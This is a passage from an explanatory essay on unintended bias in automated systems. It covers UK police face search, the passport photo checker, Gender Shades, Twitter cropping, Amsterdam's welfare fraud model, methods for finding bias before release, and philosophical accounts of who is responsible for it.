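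Most of the matches that disappeared may have been false positives, in which case the change mainly spared forces wasted work. Or footage from real crimes may be so much poorer than the laboratory's sharp photographs that even the right person often scores below the higher threshold, in which case the change hid real suspects. The National Physical Laboratory notes that police may need to adjust the threshold to suit the quality of their images. Forces could have checked by following up a few hundred of the lost matches and counting how many were right, but nobody seems to have published such a check.

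The number of leads is a proxy for the number of suspects identified, but it includes wrong matches as well as correct ones, so lowering the match threshold will always appear to help. Police forces also noticed the missing leads within weeks, whereas someone who wrongly appears on an operator's list will normally never find out. Pete Fussey, who used to review the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, asked whether the technology becomes useful only if its users accept the bias.

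The Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces now use. According to the Home Office, the software returns a match in over 99% of searches at the police's setting if the right person is in the database. The laboratory's figure at a threshold of 0.9 was 91.9%, so the police must have been using a lower one. Thresholds also aren't comparable between products. POST, the UK Parliament's science office, mentions a threshold of 0.6 for some live camera systems, with very few false alerts, but a score of 0.6 from one algorithm may be stricter than 0.8 from another.

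### The case for relying on human reviewers

The Home Office's main defence is that the software doesn't decide anything. Its results count as intelligence, not evidence, two trained people look at any face that goes forward, and investigators have to find other evidence before they act. The police have also reissued their training and guidance. The searches also help police catch violent criminals and identify missing or dead people.

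Human review should reduce the harm, but it won't necessarily reduce the inequality. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers catch nine out of ten false positives, whatever the person's race. In 1,000 searches for Black women who aren't in the database, the number that put a wrong person under investigation would fall from 99 to about 10. In 1,000 such searches for white people, it would fall from 0.4 to 0.04. The police would make far fewer mistakes, but the ratio between the groups would be the same. The reviewers' task is also difficult, because they are shown the faces that the software found most similar to the probe image among 19 million photographs.

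The Home Office asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services to examine how forces were using the searches, and the inspectors published their findings in November 2026. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face comparison software, summarises them. In some cases officers had relied too heavily on possible matches without enough of the other checks that the Home Office had emphasised as a safeguard. Forces didn't always record their searches and had kept custody images they should have deleted. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly.

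Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, well above the 56% recorded before the chiefs raised the threshold. Forces may have lowered the threshold further, submitted clearer images or counted differently, but the total isn't enough to tell which.

The missing records also weaken another part of the defence, which is that forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from these searches as of November 2025. If officers don't record a search, a later arrest is hard to trace back to it, and nobody knows how many people the police have questioned because of a false match. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members oversee local forces, responded to the laboratory's results by saying that the lack of any known harm was "more by luck than design" (APCC, 2025, as reported by DIGIT).

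### Who knew about the bias

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, learned of the bias in late November 2025, about 14 months after the police chiefs. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO's deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called it disappointing that nobody had told the office earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. The regulator couldn't have discovered the bias by trying out the software the way anyone can try a public website, because a fair test needs the algorithm, a large collection of custody images and photographs of people whose identity the tester knows.

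Because of the delay, the chiefs heard in the autumn of 2024 from forces that were losing leads, but not from the regulator, who could have argued for the people in the photographs. The regulator might not have changed the decision, but the council would have had to defend the lower threshold to someone outside policing.

The government now plans to give an outside body more power. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), published on 4 November, promises a new independent regulator that can monitor compliance and enforce standards. William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, broadly welcomed this. But in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked whether the regulator would have enough money and expertise, and wanted more detail about its powers.

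### Is the replacement in use?

The police database uses version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, while the current version is 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec told the publication that upgrades since 5.5 had greatly reduced the bias. The company has an interest in saying so, but its statement suggests that the Home Office might have reduced the bias by upgrading, without changing supplier.

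The Home Office instead chose an algorithm from another company, Idemia, for a new national face-matching service. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that the National Physical Laboratory found "no significant demographic variation in performance" and a true positive rate of 100%. In its own summary, the Home Office made the more careful claim that police can use the new algorithm at settings with no significant variation. So the result depends partly on the threshold. If forces again complain about a shortage of leads and the council lowers the threshold, some of the differences could return.

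Even the best algorithms can have very different error rates for different groups. CaraComp cites research on the top-performing system of March 2025, whose false positives were 358 times as common among West African women over 65 as among Eastern European men between 35 and 50. This figure compares two very different groups, and both rates may be tiny, so it doesn't fairly represent the typical gap.

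In December 2025 the Home Office expected to begin operational tests of the Idemia algorithm early the next year. Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026) records a parliamentary question on 10 March 2026 about when police forces would get it. A minister replied on 25 March and referred to the coming inspection. There seems to have been no announcement since then that forces have switched. Since the inspectors still found bias, forces were probably still using the old software during the inspection, more than 18 months after police chiefs heard about the problem.

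### A passport checker that worked well enough overall

In 2016 the Home Office launched an online passport photo checker, which warns applicants if their photograph has faults such as closed eyes, an open mouth or a poor background. Before the launch, officials tested it with people from a wide range of ethnic groups and found that those with very light or very dark skin had difficulty providing an acceptable picture. The Home Office released it anyway, later explaining in reply to a freedom of information request that "overall performance was judged sufficient to deploy".

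In 2020 the BBC ran more than 1,000 photographs of politicians through the checker. It rated 22% of the photographs of dark-skinned women as poor quality, compared with 9% of those of light-skinned men. Politicians' portraits aren't typical passport photographs, so rejection rates for real applicants may have been higher or lower, but the comparison between groups is more reliable as long as their portraits were of similar quality.

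As with the library's form, this gap would barely show up in an overall measure. If dark-skinned women make up 2% of applicants (an invented figure), cutting their rejection rate from 22% to 9% would lower the overall rejection rate by about a quarter of a percentage point.

The harm to each person was also fairly small. Applicants could still submit a rejected photograph and explain why they thought it was acceptable. One Black man did this in 2019 after the software mistook his lips for an open mouth. Such a mistake is insulting and can make people worry that their passport will be late, but it doesn't stop them from applying. The Home Office could therefore treat the fault as an inconvenience, and people who overrode the warning made it easier to leave the software as it was.

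In March 2021 the Home Office still hadn't installed an available update. No test of the checker seems to have been published since the BBC's, so its current performance is unknown.

### Three companies and a second test

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (sold as Face++) that guess whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. Other businesses pay to build such tools into their own programs. The researchers used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products misclassified fewer than 1% of light-skinned men, but between a fifth and a third of dark-skinned women.

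Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first study hadn't covered. These are the error rates for dark-skinned women:

| Company | First test | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three of the original companies had released new versions by then. Microsoft said it had trained its software on a larger and more varied set of faces. Amazon and Kairos are a rough comparison group, because they sold similar products in the same market but no one had publicly named them. Their high error rates make it less likely that the other three improved only because the technology was getting better everywhere.

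The comparison is limited because Raji and Buolamwini tested Amazon and Kairos only once, so those two may also have been improving from an even worse start. The second test used the same photographs as the first, so a company could have tuned its product to faces like these without improving as much on others. Lower error rates also leave open whether software should guess people's gender at all. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw the feature.

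### Twitter stops cropping

From 2018, Twitter used a trained model to crop large photographs for its timeline. The model predicted which part of a picture people would look at first, and the preview centred on that part. Twitter had checked for bias before releasing the model and found none. In September 2020, users began posting tall images with a Black face at one end and a white face at the other, and many found that the preview showed the white face.

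These posts proved little by themselves, because people tend to share striking results. Twitter's own researchers then ran a larger test with pairs of faces and found an 8% departure from equal treatment in favour of women and a 4% departure in favour of white people. In May 2021, eight months after the complaints, Twitter began showing ordinary single photographs in full in its phone apps. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the company's work on algorithmic ethics, concluded that people should decide for themselves how to crop a picture.

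Twitter could do without its cropping model, so it didn't have to make the model fair. Removing it also pleased photographers and others who disliked automatic cropping for reasons unrelated to race. Few biased systems can be fixed so conveniently. The police can't stop choosing which faces to show an operator, because nobody could look through 19 million photographs.

### What separates the kept systems from the repaired ones

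| | Police face search | Passport checker | Gender Shades companies | Twitter cropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Kept, with a replacement planned | Kept for at least five years | Improved within months | Mostly withdrawn within months |
| Who bore the harm | People with custody photographs, especially those who resemble Black women or Asian people under suspicion | Applicants, especially dark-skinned women | People misclassified by businesses that bought the software | People missing from previews |
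| Who paid for the fix | Police, in lost leads; the Home Office, for new software | The Home Office | The companies | Twitter, though it lost little |
| Who knew | The Home Office and police chiefs, long before the public | The Home Office, before launch | Everyone, once the study appeared | Everyone, once users posted their tests |
| Could outsiders test it? | No | Yes | Yes, as customers | Yes, by posting pictures |

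The size of the disparity doesn't explain why some organisations act and others don't. Twitter withdrew a model that slightly favoured white faces, while police chiefs went back to a setting at which wrong matches were far more common for some groups. Outsiders' ability to test a system isn't enough to ensure a quick response either. Anyone could upload photographs to the passport checker, and the BBC's results were as public as those of *Gender Shades*, but the Home Office was slow to act.

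Whether the organisation itself would gain or lose from a fix looks like a more promising explanation. The police would have lost leads, and the Home Office would have had to spend money to help a small share of applicants. Neither had much to gain, because people can't get a British passport from a competitor or remove their custody photographs by changing police force. By contrast, Microsoft and IBM could lose customers to a rival with better results, and Twitter's users liked the change. TUI's quick attempts to correct passengers' titles also fit this explanation, because the airline itself was flying the misloaded aircraft.

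Public knowledge also seems to matter, but partly because of the other factors. A company named in a widely reported study risks its reputation, so publicity gives it a reason to act. In the police case, the Home Office also faced publicity after December 2025, but by then it had already bought a replacement. Wilding and Boffey's documents suggest that the decision to lower the threshold again was easiest while only insiders knew about it.

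Four cases can suggest these causes but can't prove them. The Home Office ran both systems that stayed in use, and American or Chinese technology companies ran all those that changed. Slow government purchasing, or the habits of one ministry, would explain the pattern just as well as who bore the cost. The cases are also famous, perhaps because they contrast so clearly. A fairer test would start with every system in which auditors found a bias in a given year, whatever happened next, and follow them all for several years. Researchers could then compare how often organisations repaired systems when the fix was cheap and when it was expensive, separately for companies and public bodies.

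## What reduces the bias, and how good is the evidence?

Several methods can help a team find bias before release, but only GenderMag has much evidence that the resulting changes make software work better for real users. The others find plausible faults, and nobody has yet shown that fixing them makes a product fairer. Amsterdam combined more remedies than most organisations try and still abandoned its system after a pilot.

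### Asking whom the system affects

Batya Friedman, who co-wrote the 1996 definition of biased systems, also developed value sensitive design, a method for taking account of human values throughout a project. A team moves back and forth between three kinds of investigation:

- In a conceptual investigation, the team asks whom the system will affect, including people who never use it, and what matters to them. The library's list might include Sutrisno, who has only one name, and a child whose mother can't register.
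- In an empirical investigation, the team observes and interviews those people. It might watch Sutrisno fill in the form and ask what he usually does when a form demands two names.
- In a technical investigation, the team works out how particular features help or hinder what people care about, for example by comparing a compulsory surname with an optional one.

The evidence for value sensitive design comes mainly from case studies, which can't show what the same team would have built without it. The method also depends on the team's initial list of people the software will affect. If the team doesn't think of people with only one name, it won't interview Sutrisno. Nor does the method resolve conflicts between values, such as when the county wants membership figures by gender and a resident wants to keep her gender private.

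### One task with one persona

GenderMag (Gender Inclusiveness Magnifier) gives a team ready-made personas and a fixed set of questions. The personas, Abi, Tim and Pat, differ in five aspects of how they use software, all of which vary statistically by gender. Abi's habits are more common among women, Tim's are more common among men, and Pat has a mixture.

| | Abi | Tim |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for using technology | To get a task done | Partly for fun |
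| Confidence with unfamiliar technology | Lower than peers | Higher than peers |
| Attitude to risk | Avoids it | Accepts it |
| Gathering information | Comprehensively, before acting | Selectively |
| Learning | Step by step | By tinkering, sometimes too much |

According to *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (2024), analysts look for features that fail users with one of these styles, without needing to know any user's gender.

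Suppose the library's team uses Abi to check how a member finds a cookbook to borrow today. One step is narrowing the catalogue to books on the shelf at her branch. The team first asks whether Abi would think of doing this, and decides she would because she wants the book. It then asks whether she would know how. The filter is behind a small funnel icon. Tim would click it to see what happens, but Abi avoids buttons whose effect she can't predict, so the team answers "maybe not" and records her attitude to risk as the reason. Finally, it asks whether she would know that she had done the right thing. The list shrinks from 40 books to three without any message, and Abi, who tends to blame herself when software goes wrong, may think she has broken the search. Using the recorded reasons, the team can fix both problems with a button labelled "At my branch" and a line that reads "3 of 40 books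 are on the shelf here".

Teams that try the method usually find problems. *GenderMag Improves Discoverability in the Field, Especially for Women* (Murphy-Hill, Elizondo and colleagues, 2024) describes an early field study in which four professional teams recorded 99 problems. Of these, 25 involved the five styles, and developers agreed to fix 14 of the 25. *"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs* (Anderson, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2025) reports on work with three teams building AI products, including a dashboard that warns grape growers of damaging frost. The teams found 83 instances of faults in how the products presented AI information to users, and their fixes covered 47. These counts show that developers accept many of the findings, but a predicted fault may never trouble a user, and a fix can fail.

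Vorvoreanu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *From Gender Biases to Gender-Inclusive Design*, tested the fixes on people. Two researchers new to GenderMag examined Microsoft Academic, a search engine for research papers, and found ten issues. The team redesigned a paper prototype to address six of them, partly by adding feedback when someone used a filter. Twenty academics and graduate students tried either the old prototype or the new one. The researchers counted a failure whenever someone asked for help or spent a minute without working out what to do. Failures fell from 13 to 6. Women failed twice as often as men with the old version, and this gap disappeared with the new one, though four people in each group failed at the redesigned step for citing a paper.

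Twenty people are too few to support a firm conclusion. If the two versions were equally good and each failure were independent, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 6 would occur about one time in six. The only two participants who worked in interaction design also happened to get the new version.

The evidence from Google is much stronger. Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied a feature that lets engineers propose exact changes when reviewing a colleague's code. They examined it with GenderMag in 2019, redesigned it, and in 2023 analysed the logs of tens of thousands of users. With the old version, women took longer than men to use the feature for the first time. With the new version, women and men were equally likely to discover the feature at any given time, and both were 2.4 times as likely to do so as men had been with the old version. The analysis controlled for people's jobs and how long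 they had worked at Google.

The study still only compared results before and after the change, with no group that kept the old version. Google was rewriting the tool's whole front end, and GitHub had introduced a similar feature in 2018. Either could have made the feature easier to discover, regardless of GenderMag. But the study was more independent than earlier research, nearly all of which came from Oregon State University, where the method originated. People from the university trained Google's staff in one session and commented on a draft, but didn't choose the feature or analyse the data.

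GenderMag's main weakness is its narrow scope. None of its five styles concerns names, addresses or skin colour. The persona in the Microsoft test was called Abby Jones, a name that would have passed the library's three-letter rule, so testing with her would not have revealed that problem.

### Hazards and smells

Two methods published in August 2026 look more widely for unfairness while a project is under way. Broccia and colleagues adapted their fairness hazard analysis from safety engineering, in which analysts try to foresee the conditions that could lead to an accident. It has four steps:

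1. Map the process, including every decision, the people involved and the software they use.
2. Go through the map and list the places where unfair treatment could arise.
3. Rate each hazard's impact, from "none" to "critical", and its likelihood, from "rare" to "systemic", then combine the two into a level of risk.
4. Propose a change that would prevent or reduce each hazard.

Broccia and colleagues' scheme would rate the library's compulsory surname field as a critical risk. Its impact would be high, because it stops people without one from getting a card, and its likelihood would be systemic, because the rule applies every time. The obvious change is to make the field optional.

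After discussing an invented example with 12 academics, the researchers applied the method to recruitment at an international machinery manufacturer, where they found 15 hazards, and at a Swiss university school, where they found 14. Some hazards were familiar, such as tired reviewers judging later applications differently. One of the newer ones was that if the school used a language model to write interview questions, candidates who had practised with the same model might have an advantage.

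The two analysts worked separately before comparing notes, which allows a rough estimate of what they missed. At the manufacturer, one analyst found nine hazards and the other 13, with seven in common, for 15 in all. If their searches were independent and every hazard was equally easy to spot, the total would be about 9 × 13 / 7, or 17, so they would have missed about two. They probably missed more, since people with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

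Staff who knew the procedures corrected some of the findings. At the school, a manager rejected the claim that nobody was responsible for overseeing recruitment, because that was her job. The manufacturer's personnel director agreed that the layout of a CV could sway reviewers, but refused to impose a standard template because it seemed too impersonal. The researchers asked whether the proposed changes were feasible but didn't try them, so there is no evidence that hiring became fairer at either place. They also haven't tested whether different analysts would give a hazard the same rating.

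A full analysis takes hours of expert time, but a developer should be able to notice a "bias smell" during ordinary work. De Souza Santos and colleagues drew their six smells mainly from interviews about four AI projects, including a robot that applies lipstick for people with motor or visual impairments.

| Smell | What practitioners described |
|---|---|
| Context oversimplification | Training on pictures of people against a plain background, so the system can't cope with a crowded shopping centre |
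| Dataset imbalance | Having far fewer examples of some groups or categories than of others |
| Metrics inadequacies | Trusting overall accuracy, which can hide poor results in particular situations |
| Ad hoc testing | Testing on data much like the training data, or leaving out fairness |
| Individual diversity unawareness | Treating users as if they were all alike |
| Homogeneous team composition | Having nobody on the team whose experience would lead them to question an assumption |

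A smell is a reason to check a product for bias, but it doesn't prove that the product is biased. One interviewee explained how a model trained on unbalanced data could reach 90% accuracy while getting every example in one category wrong. Someone who noticed the imbalance would know to check the results for that category.

The list may partly reflect the interviewers' expectations, since they asked about each of the eight causes of fairness debt and several smells resemble those causes. A smell that occurs in nearly every project would be little help in choosing which projects to examine. Noticing a problem may not lead to a good repair. In Cowgill and colleagues' experiment, a reminder that the data might be biased did little to reduce the bias against women.

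### Does a more varied team help?

Many of the people de Souza Santos and colleagues interviewed thought that diverse teams help reduce bias. One said that without Black, Indigenous or LGBT colleagues, a team would need much more effort to understand those users' needs. This is plausible, but it is an opinion about teams in general, and the experimental results are less clear.

The student pairs with LGBTQ members rejected unfair features more consistently than other pairs, but women and minority engineers in Cowgill and colleagues' experiment didn't write detectably less biased programs. Neither study followed mixed and uniform teams through to a finished product and counted the people it failed.

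A small team also can't include every kind of user. Suppose 20 different characteristics could each cause trouble with the library's form, and each applies to 2% of residents. On average, a team of eight people picked at random would have only about three of the 20 characteristics among them. Hiring more widely would bring in some of the missing knowledge, but the team would still have to test the form on outsiders.

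### A pass mark for each group

At release, a team can define "viable" separately for each group of users. The library could require that no more than 5% of registrations fail in any group on its list, however small the group.

The difficulty is finding enough testers. If the form fails for 10% of a group, the chance that *n* testers from that group all succeed is 0.9 to the power *n*.

| Testers from the group | Chance of seeing at least one failure |
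|---|---|
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 16 | 81% |
| 29 | 95% |

With six groups, the library would need 174 testers to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure in any group with this problem. If each tester receives a £20 voucher and takes half an hour of a team member's time, the test would cost £3,480 and take 87 hours, or about two and a half weeks of one person's work, which is a lot for a team of three. The library would need even more testers to show that one group fails more often than another. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 10% and 2%, it would need about 140 in each group.

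The library also has to decide whether a single failure should block a form. A form that doesn't work for only 2% of a group would still fail with at least one of 29 testers 44% of the time, so allowing no failures would often block a good form. If the library tested 61 people per group and allowed up to two failures, the same form would pass 88% of the time. A form that didn't work for 10% of the group would still be stopped about 95% of the time, but the larger test would require 366 testers in total.

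A small team can save money by looking at why a test failed. If the form rejects the surname Ng, the developer can find the rule responsible and delete it without estimating a failure rate. She can also run thousands of real surnames through the form in a few minutes, though this won't reveal a confusing question or text that someone can't read. The team can then reserve the expensive tests with people for faults a program can't detect.

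Group pass marks only protect the groups that someone lists. A library could test by age and gender, find that every group passes, and still reject Ng. Combinations of groups matter too, since nearly all the false matches for Black people in the police face search involved women. The calculations show what such a test can detect, but none of the studies above compared teams that used group pass marks with teams that didn't.

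### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam started designing Smart Check in 2019 to choose which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes, and more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city hoped a trained model would flag fewer applicants and do so more accurately.

Amsterdam took unusual care with its welfare model, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect and limited it to 15 facts about each applicant. It left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It also consulted privacy officials and the firm Deloitte, and planned for an employee to check every case the model flagged. The city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, also lists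 assessments of the effects on privacy and human rights, and training to stop staff from trusting the model too much.

The team also presented its plans to the Participation Council, which had up to 15 members, including people on benefits. The team removed some variables, including age, in response to the council's criticism. But in March 2022 the council advised the city to stop the project. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, too few to justify processing everyone's data in this way.

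Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model on 3,400 past investigations. Before putting it into use, the city ran it on about a year of recent applications and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, people without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, even though the model did not use nationality.

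How biased the model looked depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original version:

| Measure | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants it flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged applicants it was wrong about | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

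The second measure suggests a bias against Dutch applicants, and the other three suggest the opposite. The city chose to equalise the third measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

No adjustment could have equalised everything, because the groups differed in how many applications counted as worth investigating. The figures above imply about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones. Take 60% and 50% for simplicity, and suppose a model finds 60% of these cases in each group and is wrong about a third of the people it flags. Among 100 non-Dutch applicants, it rightly flags 36 and wrongly flags 18 of the other 40, or 45%. Among 100 Dutch applicants, it rightly flags 30 and wrongly flags 15 of the other 50, or 30%. The model is equally good by two measures and unequal by another. (The difference between 60% and 47% may itself be partly due to biased decisions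 in past investigations.)

To correct the bias, the city reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to others. Among cases that hadn't, it did the reverse. In testing, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost vanished, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The city had not examined parents in its own bias analysis.

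### What the pilot showed

In 2023 the city ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications. This time women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than others. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model led to more investigations than before and was barely better than staff at finding applications that deserved one. One likely reason is that more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas staff normally flagged about 7% of people. A higher threshold could have reduced investigations, but the threshold doesn't explain why the bias reversed.

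The city gives a more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam. It reports that the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts conflict on performance, and this is hard to resolve from the pilot because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the old screening, leaving nothing to compare it with. The city's caution about bias is reasonable. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of everyone (an invented figure), chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in eleven.

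In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because the city couldn't be certain the model didn't discriminate. The team had wanted about another year to improve it. The city estimated it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, on a system it had once expected to save €2.4 million a year.

Staff went back to choosing cases themselves, although the city's earlier tests had found them more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that this was also a decision to accept bias. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its staff but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

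### What planning can't settle in advance

Some of Amsterdam's precautions worked. The trial without consequences exposed the first bias before it could harm anyone, and because the city had made fairness a condition of continuing, it had grounds to stop. The Home Office, by contrast, found a performance gap in its passport photo checker before launch and released the checker anyway.

The correction was less successful because it balanced the results only for old applications, and that didn't last. Hilde Weerts, interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that "you can only really determine discrimination once it has already occurred". That is too pessimistic for the library's three-letter rule, since a developer can remove it and retest the software in minutes. Smart Check had no single rule to delete, and its fairness depended on who applied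 next. For such a system, a team needs to keep measuring after release and decide beforehand what result would make it stop using the system.

Better measurements wouldn't have answered the Participation Council's objection to screening all applicants in order to catch a few. Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser who also opposed the project, asked why Amsterdam didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but hadn't applied. The kind of conceptual investigation Friedman recommends would raise such questions at the start. The council did raise its objection with the city a year before the pilot, but it could only advise.

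## Who is responsible for a bias that nobody intended?

The people mainly responsible for an unintended bias are those who should have checked for it and, once someone has reported it, those who could fix it and don't. Philosophers disagree about whether the person who wrote the faulty rule also deserves blame. Courts in the United States and Britain often don't need to answer that question, because some discrimination claims succeed without proof that anyone meant to discriminate.

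Part of the difficulty is the word "responsible". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, the concept overlaps with accountability, liability, blame and causation. One of these can apply without another, as when a developer causes harm without deserving blame for it, or a company owes compensation even though all its staff were careful.

### Does the developer deserve blame?

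Take the developer who set the library form's default minimum for surnames at three letters without ever thinking of names like Ng.

The most lenient view is that blame requires awareness. Jennifer Saul, writing in 2013 about women in philosophy, argued that people don't deserve blame for a bias they are completely unaware of and have only because they live in a sexist culture. Neil Levy holds more generally that people are responsible for an act only if they are aware of the facts that make it morally significant. The developer knew she was setting a minimum length, but not that some residents had shorter names, so Levy's view would excuse her. That seems right if she had no way of finding out, but too lenient if she had a list of residents' names on her desk and never looked at it.

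Jules Holroyd points out that people can become aware of a bias in several ways. The developer wouldn't have discovered her assumption through introspection, but she could have inferred that, like most people, she was probably wrong about some names, or observed the mistake by running the town's surnames through the form.

Other philosophers put more weight on control. People can't switch off an association at will, so Saul doesn't blame them for still having it after they learn of it, but she thinks they can deserve blame if they know they are likely to be biased and take no precautions. Holroyd and Daniel Kelly describe precautions that change a person's surroundings, such as removing names from exam papers before marking. By this standard, the developer has less excuse than an interviewer with the same bias, because she can reread and change her rule at any time, while an interviewer's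 bias can affect a judgment within seconds during a conversation.

Angela Smith thinks neither awareness nor control is necessary for responsibility. In *Responsibility for Attitudes* (2005), she discusses someone who forgets a close friend's birthday. Nobody decides to forget, but the friend can reasonably feel hurt, because people tend to remember what matters to them. Michael Brownstein has applied a similar view to implicit bias. On this view, the developer's responsibility depends on why she didn't think of Ng. If she made sure the form accepted her colleagues' names but didn't think Chinese residents' names were worth the trouble, the rule reflects badly on her. If she copied it from an older form in a hurry, it reveals little about her. The code would look the same either way, so this view is hard to apply to software that a stranger wrote years ago.

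George Sher, in *Who Knew?* (2009), argues that people can be responsible for what they should have known. In one of his examples, a mother leaves the family dog in a hot van while she collects her children from school. A dispute there keeps her for hours, and she forgets the dog. Most people would say she was at fault, although she never thought of the danger. Natalia Washington and Daniel Kelly add that what people should know depends partly on their job and on what others have already discovered. So a developer in 1985 had a better excuse than one today, who can find W3C's advice on names in a minute.

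Gideon Rosen argues that people are to blame for acting out of ignorance only if the ignorance is itself their fault, meaning that it results from something they did while knowing it was wrong. For instance, a developer might have skipped a test that she had promised to run. Often there is no such act, or nobody can find it, so Rosen concludes that we can rarely be confident that a particular person is blameworthy.

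The "should have known" view still seems to fit software best, because published guidance gives developers a standard to meet. Rosen's objection is strongest for a junior developer whom nobody told about the guidance. In her case, the library that gave her the job looks more at fault than she does.

Robin Zheng separates the question of whether an action shows a fault in someone's character from the question of whether that person should bear the burden of putting things right. These theories tend to treat the two as one. The developer could owe Ng an apology and a corrected form even if the developer's colleagues have no reason to think worse of her.

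### When many people share the work

Other people besides the developer contributed to the mistake. An analyst asked for a rule to block junk entries without saying how it should work. The head librarian approved the form on the experts' advice, and a tester checked only what was in the requirement. Each of them can truthfully say that somebody else could have prevented the mistake.

Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 essay *Accountability in a Computerized Society* called this difficulty in assigning responsibility the problem of many hands. We normally blame a person who both caused a harm and was at fault. In a large project, the person whose work led directly to the harm may not be the one who made the careless decision, and several people may have contributed a little to both the harm and the carelessness. The essay discussed the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave at least six patients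 massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, some of them fatal. The causes involved software, hardware and management, so no one person's conduct fully accounted for the overdoses.

Sharing the work can also make the mistake more likely. Suppose five people review the library's form, and each has a 30% chance of noticing the problem. The chance that all five miss it is 17%. If each relies on the others and looks less carefully, so that each has only a 15% chance of noticing it, the chance that all five miss it rises to 44%. Both detection rates are invented.

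Nissenbaum described three other barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, revisits them for systems that learn from data. Developers may dismiss a fault as a "bug", as if errors were unavoidable. That excuse fits the library's rule poorly, because the rule did exactly what its author wrote. People may also blame the computer, as when a clerk tells Ng that "the system won't take it". Finally, companies may own software and profit from it without accepting liability for the harm it causes.

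Nissenbaum proposed three remedies:

- The profession should agree on a standard of care for producing software, so that people can distinguish negligence from bad luck.
- Organisations should keep accountability separate from compensation, because a payment to the victim doesn't explain what went wrong or who should have prevented it.
- The law should impose strict liability for defective consumer software and for software with a large effect on society. Under strict liability, a producer pays for the harm whether or not anyone was careless.

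Strict liability avoids the problem of many hands because nobody has to identify the careless person. It also gives the producer, who is best placed to find faults, a reason to look for them. But it would probably do little for Ng. A missing library card is worth so little money that she is unlikely to sue, and a producer who knows that has less reason to look for the fault.

Without such remedies, people often blame whoever is nearest. NEBHE's *A Tech Blame Game* warns that looking for one culprit when a group is at fault can scapegoat that person and hide the real problem. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame when an automated system fails. An article on AIhub adds that these people also quietly correct errors every day, and the system gets credit for being reliable. At the library, this would be the clerk who registers rejected residents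 by hand, so the head librarian never hears of a problem with the form.

### Can a form have values?

One possible answer is that the values are in the software, even if no person intended the bias. Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) is the best-known defence of this idea. As Stinson summarises it, an artefact can be political because someone designed it to settle a political issue, or because it requires or strongly suits certain political relationships. Winner's most famous example is a group of bridges over Long Island's parkways. The planner Robert Moses supposedly had them built too low for buses in order to keep poor and Black New Yorkers away from a public beach. Bernward Joerges later disputed the story, partly because buses weren't allowed on those parkways anyway.

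Joseph Pitt argues that only people have values. A bridge's plans show its height, but nobody can point to a value on the drawing. Any artefact also results from decisions that many people made for different reasons, so it is unclear whose values it would contain.

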